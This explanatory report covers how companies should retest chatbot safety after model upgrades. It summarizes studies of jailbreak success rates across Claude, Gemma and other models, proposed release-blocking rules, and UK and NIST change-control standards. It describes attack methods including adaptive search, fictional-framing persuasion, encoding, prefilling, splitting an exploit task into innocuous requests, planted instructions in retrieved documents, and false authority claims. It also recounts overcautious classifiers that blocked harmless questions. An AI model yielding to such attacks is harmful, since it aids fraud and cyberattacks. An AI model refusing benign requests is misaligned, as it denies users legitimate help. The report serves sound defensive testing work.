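### Three Claude models under the same attacks

Nicola Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybersecurity to child safety. An open-weight model without the usual refusals automatically turned each request into jailbreak attempts.

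The study used four types of attack:

- In adaptive search, the attacker tries several wordings, reads the target's replies, drops the weak attempts and develops the promising ones.
- In iterative refinement, it keeps rewriting one prompt to get past the target's last refusal.
- In one-shot persuasion, it presents the request once in a frame that makes it seem acceptable, such as research or fiction, without seeing any reply first.
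- Fixed templates disguise the request in a standard way, for example by encoding it, whatever the target does.

Adaptive search and iterative refinement are both adaptive attacks, which the attacker rewrites in response to the target's refusals or defences. The visitor to the furniture shop's website who asked for a scam email "for a crime novel" used one-shot persuasion.

A fast automatic scorer first picked out answers that looked harmful. Five models from five different companies then judged each of these answers, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of them rated the answer harmful. He ran adaptive search and persuasion on all 7,826 requests against all three models, with these attack success rates:

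| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The newest model had the highest attack success rate. The biggest change was in persuasion, which succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1. An attacker who made a single attempt at Fable 5.1, with no feedback, did almost as well as one who searched for an attack that worked.

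The change also varied by subject. For criminal and economic requests, the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.5 percent on Fable 5 to 15.7 percent on Fable 5.1. For child safety, the success rate of adaptive search fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent. Opus 4.8 had different weaknesses. Across both types of attack, 26.7 percent of attempts involving phishing or ransomware succeeded on Opus 4.8, compared with rates at or near zero on the two Fable models; 45.6 percent of attempts involving psychological manipulation succeeded on Fable 5.1.

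A company that moves from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 would therefore swap one set of weaknesses for another, and the overall rate wouldn't show this. Its reviewers need separate results for the subjects that matter to their product. The furniture shop might care most about fraud, because a scammer could use its assistant to write convincing messages about sofa deliveries.

### Requests the model answered

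The three models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0 percent of the attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1 percent and Fable 5.1 to 76.4 percent. An empty response can't be harmful, so a model that replies less often gets a lower attack success rate even if it is just as easy to fool when it does reply.

Franco therefore also calculated success rates for answered attempts only. Adaptive search then succeeded 10.13 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.74 percent against Fable 5 and 12.07 percent against Fable 5.1. Most of Fable 5's apparent advantage under adaptive search came from replying less often. But persuasion succeeded 3.07, 0.69 and 9.50 percent of the time against the same three models, so it still worked almost 14 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

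For a security review, the rate over all attempts matters more, because it measures how often attackers get what they want. The rate for answered attempts helps explain a change and predict the effect of the next one. Suppose a company using Fable 5 gets complaints about empty replies and makes the model answer every request. If attacks succeeded equally often on the newly answered requests, adaptive search would succeed almost 10 percent of the time instead of 5.

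### How far the comparison holds

The study's main weakness is that the attacker changed as well as the target model. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and used a newer attacker model. Some of the increase might therefore come from a better attacker, which made a large difference in Gray Swan's coding tests.

Franco gives three reasons to think that the new attacker doesn't fully explain the results. The two attackers were similar in size and came from the same model family. A stronger attacker also shouldn't have made Fable 5.1 look safer on child safety. And it should have raised the rates for both types of attack by roughly the same factor, but the rate for persuasion rose far more than the rate for adaptive search.

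Franco's last argument is weaker than he suggests. His table shows a rise from 9.74 to 12.07 percent between the Fable models under adaptive search when he counts only answered attempts, though he writes that there was no gap. The new attacker might also be better at inventing persuasive stories. Franco defends only the direction of the change and considers its size uncertain. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but he hadn't done so.

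One of the five judges rated only 20 percent of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four rated between 58 and 67 percent harmful. Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate however many judges had to agree that an answer was harmful. But the ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 depended on that number, with Fable 5.1 doing worse only when at least three judges had to agree.

Franco abandoned iterative refinement on Fable 5.1 because of the cost and never ran the fixed templates on it. The templates had succeeded in at most 0.17 percent of attempts on the other two models, but nobody knows whether they would have revealed the change in Fable 5.1. The results come from one institute's white paper, and human readers did not check them on a large scale. Franco also tested the models without the system prompts, filters and monitoring that a finished product would normally have.

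Anthropic's own tests support part of the finding. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that, when sent plain harmful requests with no system prompt, the model gave a harmless answer 94.67 percent of the time, compared with 96.94 percent for Fable 5. The share of harmful answers therefore rose from about 3 to 5 percent. Anthropic's reviewers also found the new model somewhat more susceptible to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate, which is the weakness that persuasion attacks exploit.

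With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat app, the difference almost vanished, and both models gave harmless answers to plain requests about 99.5 percent of the time. People using the app might have seen little change, but a company that built its own product on the model without similar instructions would have got the weaker behaviour. Anthropic says the app's prompt only partly fixed the susceptibility to framing that makes a request seem legitimate.

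In cybersecurity, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. In its test, an attacker model could call the target up to 400 times, was told when a safeguard had blocked a request, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The result is consistent with Franco, who found low rates for both Fable models in cybersecurity. It also shows why a reassuring result in one subject shouldn't be assumed to hold in others.

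Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. They found no universal jailbreak, but in 10 sessions they split a task into small requests to Fable 5.1 that Anthropic's rules allow. In four of those sessions, they produced a working attack after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. A test suite that scores each request separately would miss this method.

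### What replaying old attacks can miss

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) provides a more direct test of stored attack suites, using four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Mitra developed attacks against each generation separately, using a program that repeatedly altered and recombined jailbreaks and kept those that worked best. He then replayed each set of attacks on the other three generations.

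The fresh attacks succeeded 19.0 percent of the time against Gemma 2 and 33.7 percent against its successor, Gemma 3, so an attacker starting from scratch would have found the newer model easier to break. But when Mitra replayed attacks from other generations on Gemma 3, they succeeded only 4.5 to 6.7 percent of the time. A team upgrading from Gemma 2 could have replayed its old attacks, seen the rate fall from 19.0 percent to less than 7, and wrongly concluded that the new model was much safer.

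The old attacks were misleading because the program had fitted them to the old model's weaknesses. Any suite of past successes has the same bias, since the old model failed on those attacks by definition. If the new model does better on them, this shows only that those attacks have stopped working.

DeepSeek's public jailbreak carried over perfectly, while most of Mitra's attacks didn't. One likely reason is that people share jailbreaks that work on many requests, whereas Mitra's program searched for attacks that worked on one model. A stored suite should therefore include both well-known public jailbreaks and attacks on the company's own product.

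Harmful requests with no jailbreak would have given a warning in the Gemma case, because their success rate rose from 5.2 percent on Gemma 2 to 11.3 percent on Gemma 3. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the old jailbreak exposed the weakness. Both tests take little effort, so there is little reason to run only one.

Mitra ran his program only three times against each model and treats the results as suggestive. An earlier version of his paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made replayed attacks look 6 to 16 times as successful at producing harmful content as they were. Even after he corrected this, a larger judge model agreed with only 74 percent of the "harmful" verdicts it checked.

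Fixed attacks can make a defence, like a model, look safer than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

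Two of these defences use the prompt to protect a model from planted instructions. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. A standard set of fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1 percent, but an automated search that kept adjusting its attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defences.

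Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and tested each defence on its own, so their attack success rates don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed against a product with several defences. But a team that reports a 1 percent attack success rate from a fixed suite has tested only the attacks in that suite, and a determined attacker will try others.

### Newer models do resist better on average

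There is also good evidence that models are getting harder to jailbreak. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting 660 prompts on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was particularly clear within each family. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the original question, so the older models' higher rates aren't just due to replies that agreed to help but didn't fully answer.

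This is compatible with the results for Fable 5.1, because a downward trend over many releases can include individual releases where the rate rises. In Franco's study, the rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 before it rose again, and Mitra found the lowest rate in Gemma 4, straight after the highest in Gemma 3. A company deciding whether to switch models needs to know whether the rate rose or fell in one particular release, which it can't learn from the average.

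The attacks also differed. All the methods in *JailMeter* were already public, so developers could train newer models to resist them. This may be why resistance to known methods improves more steadily than resistance to attacks written for the new model.

Huang and colleagues noticed that smaller models sometimes resisted an attack only because they couldn't follow its complicated instructions. A more capable model might understand the same instructions and carry them out. The furniture shop should keep attacks that failed on its old model, because a few may start working after an upgrade.

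Results for agents are also mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, measuring how often agents broke rules while pursuing a goal, which is a different problem from jailbreaking. Newer models broke rules less often than older ones in five families and more often in four, with the clearest increases in Grok and GPT.

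A single release can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but was slightly more vulnerable to harmful system prompts and to prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. One of the attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro used prefilling. A shop could accept the greater vulnerability to prefilling if its customers can't use it, while a company that offers it to outside developers might not.

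### Why defences need testing again too

A company that switches models usually keeps its system prompt and classifiers, but these may no longer work as well.

Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI products, reports that one customer's agent resisted 94 percent of prompt injections with GPT-4o but only 71 percent after an upgrade to GPT-4.1 (Zang, *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*). Zang attributes the drop to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally, including instructions planted in the documents it retrieves. The customer added a classifier for the model's output, restricted the agent's tools more tightly, and rewrote the system prompt for the new model.

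This is a vendor's account of one unnamed customer, and Promptfoo has a commercial interest in persuading companies to test more. Zang doesn't report the number of attacks or a separate test of the explanation. But the explanation is plausible. Following instructions more faithfully makes a model more useful to honest users, and it can also make the model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

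A rule in the system prompt may also have less effect on the new model, as OpenAI's confirmation policy did on GPT-6 Astra. Developers who train defences into a model have to repeat that training for each model, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences. If the furniture shop has trained its own copy of an open model to refuse certain requests, it will have to do so again after an upgrade.

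Replacing the main model can change how much a separate classifier helps, because that depends on which attacks get past the main model. Suppose 100 attacks get past the shop's old model, 80 using technical tricks and 20 using persuasion. The classifier blocks 90 percent of the harmful answers to technical attacks but only 40 percent of those to persuasion, so it lets through 8 technical and 12 persuasive attacks, 20 in total.

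The new model also lets 100 attacks through, but 20 are technical and 80 are persuasive. The same classifier now misses 2 of the technical attacks and 48 of the persuasive ones, 50 in total. Neither the new model nor the classifier looks worse when the shop tests it alone, but the assistant as a whole gives two and a half times as many harmful answers as before.

The new model's answers may also look different. When Franco read a sample of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the answers began by refusing, criticising the request or taking an educational tone, then supplied what the attacker wanted. Anthropic saw similar answers in its own tests, including one that declined to name an injection dose but then gave details about injecting more safely. A classifier that gives too much weight to an answer's opening, or a tester who reads only the first few lines, could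 miss such answers.

The supplier may change its classifiers at the same time as the model. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers with a "safety margin", so they also block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. For Fable 5.1, it changed the classifiers to block fewer harmless requests and let users look for flaws in source code. A company that moves from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 therefore changes both its model and a safeguard.

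Default settings can cause the same problem. Zang warns that the adjustable safety filters on some newer Gemini models block nothing by default, while those on others block anything they rate as medium risk or higher. A developer who relied on the stricter default could lose a safeguard by changing only the model's name in the code. The shop should specify its settings explicitly and check them after every upgrade.

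### Testing the shop's new model

When the furniture shop compares its complete assistant on the old and new models, it can start with plain harmful requests and its stored attack suite, because both are quick to run. In Mitra's study, replaying a set of attacks took about 8 minutes, while developing a new set took about 4 hours. At those speeds, the shop could replay old attacks after every change and develop new ones whenever it changes the model or a safeguard.

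The shop has to develop fresh attacks against each version separately. If it develops attacks on the new version and then replays them on the old one, the new version will look worse than it is, for the same reason that replaying old attacks can make it look better. If a better attacker model has become available since the last review, the shop should retest the old version with it rather than rely on the earlier result.

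The shop can learn something useful without running thousands of steps for each request. In Franco's study, just over half of the successful searches against each Fable model succeeded at the first step, so the shop would probably learn more from a short search on many requests than from a long search on a few.

Some of the attacks should fit the shop's own business. A customer might claim to be a branch manager who is allowed to approve refunds, or say that a colleague has already agreed to one. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepts claims of authority it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A standard set of harmful requests wouldn't measure this, because a refund is harmful only if the customer isn't entitled to it.

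The shop should also decide, before it sees the results, how large a rise in successful jailbreaks would stop the switch. If the new model is faster, cheaper and better at describing sofas, staff will have a reason to explain away a bad result.

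## When a test result should block a release: two proposed rules

Two proposals from 2026 could help the furniture shop decide in advance which test results should stop a release. The first is to count successful attacks and hold the release if the number has risen too much. The second is to rate how much harm a successful jailbreak could do.

### Cisco's limits of 3 and 15 points

The counting rule comes from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI and so benefits if companies test more. They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. They ran 2,006 single-turn attacks on each model, with one message and one answer per attack. They also ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models, in which the attacker adapts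 to the model's answers.

Single-turn attacks succeeded most often with a few techniques and types of content. Across all the models, the most effective technique succeeded 37.5 percent of the time, and hate speech was the most vulnerable type of content, at 27.5 percent. Conley and Chang suggest tracking the success rates for the three most effective techniques and the three most vulnerable content types. If any of these six rates rises by more than 3 percentage points between releases, the company could hold the new version for review.

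Their other limit applies to a single version. If its single-turn and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction, someone should review it manually before deployment.

The 3-point rule would have held back Claude Fable 5.1. In Franco's study, the attack success rate was higher for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 by 3.73 points under adaptive search, 7.21 points under one-shot persuasion and 5.47 points overall. With 7,826 requests per attack, chance would rarely move a result by one point, so reviewers would first have had to check whether Franco's newer attacker model caused the increase.

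A short list of the worst techniques might have left out persuasion, because it succeeded only 0.42 percent of the time on Fable 5. A limit in percentage points also allows large relative increases in attacks that rarely succeeded before. If persuasion's success rate had risen to 3.4 percent, it would have worked about eight times as often and still been within the limit.

### When the attacker can reply

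A scammer on the furniture shop's website can answer a refusal with a better story, so a single-turn test covers only part of the risk. Conley and Chang's results show how much the two kinds of test can differ:

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
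| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same single-turn results, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. The two Grok rows differ only in whether reasoning was on, and multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often with it off. This matters for change approval because a team that turned reasoning off to save money might not think of it as a security change.

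Eight of the 15 models exceeded the 15-point limit, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. Its negative gap is odd, because an attacker who may send several messages can stop after one, and so should do at least as well as an attacker limited to one. The two tests evidently used attacks of different difficulty, which may also explain some of the gap for other models.

A large gap is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a model with a small gap can still be unsafe. If both kinds of attack succeeded 60 percent of the time, for example, there would be no gap. The shop would learn more by comparing each result with its own baseline.

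### How often chance would hold a release

Conley and Chang chose 3 points because it was more than the largest margin of error for any model's single-turn rate, ±2.11 points. That margin applies to one rate measured on 2,006 prompts, but the rule compares two rates. The margin for the difference between two such rates is about ±2.98 points, so a 3-point limit is only just wide enough. The rule also applies to individual techniques, each of which accounts for only some of the 2,006 prompts. Conley and Chang warn against relying on small groups of prompts, but their rule doesn't set a minimum number of prompts per technique.

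Suppose the shop tries a technique 200 times on each version, and the true attack success rate is 10 percent on both. The expected number of successes is 20 for each version, and the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √(2 × 200 × 0.1 × 0.9), which is 6. The new version exceeds the 3-point limit if the attack succeeds at least seven more times on it than on the old one, which happens by chance about 14 percent of the time.

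If the shop tests 20 techniques this way, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is 1 − 0.86^20, or about 95 percent. The shop would hold almost every release, including those that changed nothing, and staff would soon ignore the rule. With 2,000 attempts per technique on each version, the chance of a false hold across all 20 techniques falls below 2 percent.

If the true rise is exactly 3 points, the same as the limit, the rule catches it about half the time, however many attempts the team runs. If the true rate goes from 10 to 15 percent, the rule catches the rise about 70 percent of the time with 200 attempts and 97 percent with 2,000. A team that wants to catch 3-point rises reliably has to set a lower limit. With a limit of 1.5 points, it would need about 8,000 attempts per technique to keep false holds as rare as before.

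Testing in two steps would take fewer attempts. The shop could try every technique 200 times, then make 2,000 fresh attempts with those that exceeded the limit. If nothing had changed, about three of the 20 techniques would need the longer test. The shop should judge the longer test by itself, because chance helped push the first results over the limit. It should also use a lower limit in the first step, or it will miss many real rises.

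An attack that never succeeds in testing may still succeed after release. If its true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Zero successes in 300 attempts is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 1 percent, at which 10,000 real attempts would produce about 100 successes.

These calculations treat attempts as independent, but attempts with the same prompt are related. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from 20 open models. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but for nearly one in five, the scores included both 0 and 1.

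The shop therefore needs many different prompts and several runs of each. Ten runs each of 20 prompts give much less information about a technique than 200 different prompts would, but a single run of each prompt can miss an attack that works one time in three. Angell and colleagues use the average score to measure how strong a jailbreak is and the highest score to measure whether it ever works. The average is better for comparing versions, and the highest score is closer to what a persistent attacker will get. Running the same prompts on both versions also removes some of the noise, because a prompt that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other.

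### When the test changes too

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) try to separate changes in a model's security from changes in the attacks and judges that testers use. MLCommons develops shared benchmarks for AI.

The benchmark has 264 harmful requests in 11 categories. Each of eight open-weight models receives every request twice over, first in plain form and then disguised by known single-turn jailbreaks. The same judges score both sets of answers. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

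Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent for plain requests to 18.65 percent under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, the gap was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller gap doesn't show that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed between the two versions.

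They grade a model by dividing its rate of unsafe answers by that of a fixed reference model on the same test. The shop can use the last approved version as its reference. Suppose that version's attack success rate was 10 percent on the old test and is 15 percent on an updated one. If the new version's rate on the updated test is 16 percent, most of the apparent rise from 10 to 16 percent comes from the change in the test.

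The gap alone is a poor reason to approve a release. Suppose a model's unsafe answers rise from 5 to 10 percent for plain requests and from 15 to 18 percent under attack. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, although the model has become less safe in both cases. An average can also hide a serious weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe answers under this benchmark's attacks than for plain requests, but in FAR.AI's tests an old public jailbreak worked on it every time.

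The judges are the benchmark's weakest part. When Maple and colleagues checked them against human ratings, the judges had passed 16.4 percent of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. If they did, the judges would have flagged at least 37.9 percent of all answers, but they flagged only 18.65 percent under attack. The answers in the check were probably harder to judge than most.

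A judge with those error rates would weaken the 3-point rule. It would flag 83.6 percent of unsafe answers and 37.9 percent of safe ones, so each 1-point rise in the true rate of unsafe answers would raise the measured rate by only 0.457 points. The true rate would have to rise by about 6.6 points before the shop saw a 3-point rise.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

The other proposal arose from a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 redirected risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8.

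On June 12, the US government imposed export controls requiring Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the suspension the next day.

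The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and users began to regain access on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

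Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If so, attackers gained little from jailbreaking Fable 5. But Anthropic was defending a product the government had just taken off the market, and it hasn't published the tests in full.

The 3-point rule couldn't have settled this disagreement, because it is based only on how often the technique worked before and after the new classifier, not on whether an attacker gained anything when it worked.

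### Anthropic's severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with partners. The rating depends on four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
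- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

Reviewers score each of these and add up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if nobody can fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another one.

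Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get CJS-0. A rating can also rise over time. A technique that one trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but gets the full score once somebody posts it online. Reviewers therefore need to reassess old ratings as well as rerun old attacks.

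A drawback of comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is that each company can count its competitors' models among those tools. If several companies release models that can do the same dangerous thing, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers can get from the others, so every company can give a jailbreak of its own model a low rating.

The scale also depends on what Anthropic wants its classifiers to stop. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

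| Group | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until it can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow much of it, but still block a large share as a safety margin |
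| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

On this view, a jailbreak isn't very serious if it gets past the classifiers but unlocks only something in the safety margin. Anthropic put the Amazon finding in that category. Anthropic would worry most about a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

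Fraud and scams that don't involve malware are outside the scope of these classifiers, and so is getting the model to reveal its system prompt. That excludes most of the furniture shop's problems. A customer who talks the assistant into an undeserved refund gains no ability to attack computers, but the shop loses money. The shop can use the same four questions, but it has to replace capability gain with something like the amount an attacker could take.

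The draft is also incomplete as a release rule. Anthropic promises to start deploying protective measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, but it doesn't name a severity level that would block the release of a new version. A company that adopts the scale has to set that level itself, for example by blocking any release with an unfixed jailbreak rated high or critical.

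### The cost of refusing honest users

Maple and colleagues point out that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", but neither rule penalizes a safeguard for refusing honest users.

Fable 5 showed how overly strict safeguards can hurt honest users. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, asking "What is protein?" switched a user to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune (2026)). The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return flagged even more harmless coding and debugging requests.

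Anthropic had accepted this drawback deliberately. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. On August 7, it announced that the update had reduced biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85 percent.

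Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the change made jailbreaks easier, though they can see how much more useful it made the model.

Wrongly blocking a task can reduce security if the task then goes to a more vulnerable model, as happened with Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier in Anthropic's browser tests.

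The number of honest messages blocked for each extra attack stopped depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the shop's assistant gets 100,000 messages a month, of which 100 are attacks. A stricter classifier blocks 90 of the attacks instead of 70, but also blocks another 1 percent of honest messages. That is about 1,000 messages, or 50 for each extra attack stopped. This might be worth it if each attack could empty a customer's account, but not if the attacks only got the assistant to write rude poems.

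### What each rule would miss

The two rules disagree most about attacks that are rare but serious, and they share some blind spots:

| Test result | 3-point rule | Severity scale |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion succeeds 7.63 percent of the time instead of 0.42 percent | Holds the release | Depends on what the answers give attackers |
| Testers find one universal jailbreak in 7,826 attempts | Passes, because the rate rises by about 0.01 points | Probably a high rating |
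| A planted review gets a £20 refund more often than before | Holds the release if the rise exceeds 3 points | Outside its scope |
| The assistant refuses 1 percent more honest customers | Passes | No rating |

Counting successful attacks works best for small, frequent harms, where the shop can estimate its losses from the attack success rate. For severe harms, one confirmed success should block a release. If a tester gets the assistant to reveal another customer's address, the shop should find the cause before it releases anything, even if the attack worked only once in 2,000 attempts.

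The shop also needs a limit on wrong refusals, measured by running a fixed set of real customer questions on both versions. Without that limit, the team can always fix a failed security test by making the assistant refuse more.

Severity ratings involve more judgement than counts, and the people who want to release a product have a reason to rate its flaws as minor. Someone outside the product team should therefore assign the rating, and the shop should keep a written record of the reasons. If a jailbreak gets a low rating because "any other chatbot would do the same", the next reviewer can check that by trying it on another chatbot.

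## Laws and standards that require a changed system to be assessed again

The furniture shop can set its own limits for blocking a release, but it can't always choose which changes to assess. Several laws and published standards require a company to assess its system again after certain changes. Some apply to every change, however small, while others apply only to "major" or "substantial" changes. The company often has to work out what those words mean.

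### What counts as a major update

Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should treat major updates to an AI system "as though a new version of a model has been developed", and test and evaluate its security again. The Code doesn't define "major", so a company has to decide for itself whether, for example, a new refund tool qualifies.

The Code is voluntary, and it only recommends retesting after a major update. The retesting provision uses "should", which marks a recommendation, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement for companies that follow the Code.

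The wording for smaller changes is stricter. Developers and operators "shall" analyse the security risks when "a new setting or configuration option is implemented or updated". Another provision recommends logging changes to "system prompts or other model configuration", which implies that a system prompt is part of the configuration. On that reading, a company that follows the Code has to analyse the risks of a one-line prompt edit but can skip new tests after a major update. The analysis doesn't have to include tests either, so a reviewer could comply by reading the new line and considering how an attacker might exploit it.

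Companies that use a released model have a firmer duty to test it. They "shall" evaluate it again themselves, and they have to tell users before they update a model. These duties would apply to the furniture shop, which is probably both a developer and an operator under the Code because it adapted a model into an assistant and runs that assistant.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the Code into a standard with almost the same wording on all these points. It adopted the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on December 8, 2025, and national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Companies can choose whether to follow it, unless a contract or law requires them to. The UK government has promised to update the Code to match, but its page listed no update as of May 2026.

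### Rules that cover every change

Two controls in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), apply whatever the size of a change. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, and many other organisations choose to.

Under control CM-3, an organisation decides which types of change need formal approval. It then reviews each proposed change of those types, considers the effect on security, and approves or rejects it. An organisation that thinks of its AI product's system prompt as marketing copy could leave prompts off the list, and changes to them would then skip this review.

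CM-4 requires organizations to analyze "changes to the system to determine potential security and privacy impacts" before making them, according to myctrl.tools' *CM-4 Impact Analyses*. The people who do this analysis need enough technical skill to understand both the change and its security consequences.

NIST groups systems by how much harm a security failure could do. NIST Mapper's *Impact Analyses (CM-4)* shows that CM-4, which requires organisations to analyse the impact of changes, applies to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, while CM-3, which requires formal approval, applies only to moderate and high. An organisation therefore has to analyse a prompt edit to a low-impact assistant but doesn't have to approve it formally. For high-impact systems, Open Security Architecture also lists a requirement to analyse changes in a separate test environment before they go live.

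Another addition to CM-4, for moderate- and high-impact systems, requires organisations to check after a change that the affected security controls still work. This requirement suits AI products because a new model can make a classifier less useful even when the classifier itself hasn't changed.

NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general and is now preparing "overlays" that adapt them to particular kinds of AI. In January, NIST (2026) published a discussion draft for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast when a machine will break down or which job applicant will do well. The draft includes CM-4, adding guidance without changing the requirement, and proposes adding CM-3. A separate volume will cover generative AI, the kind in the shop's assistant, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027.

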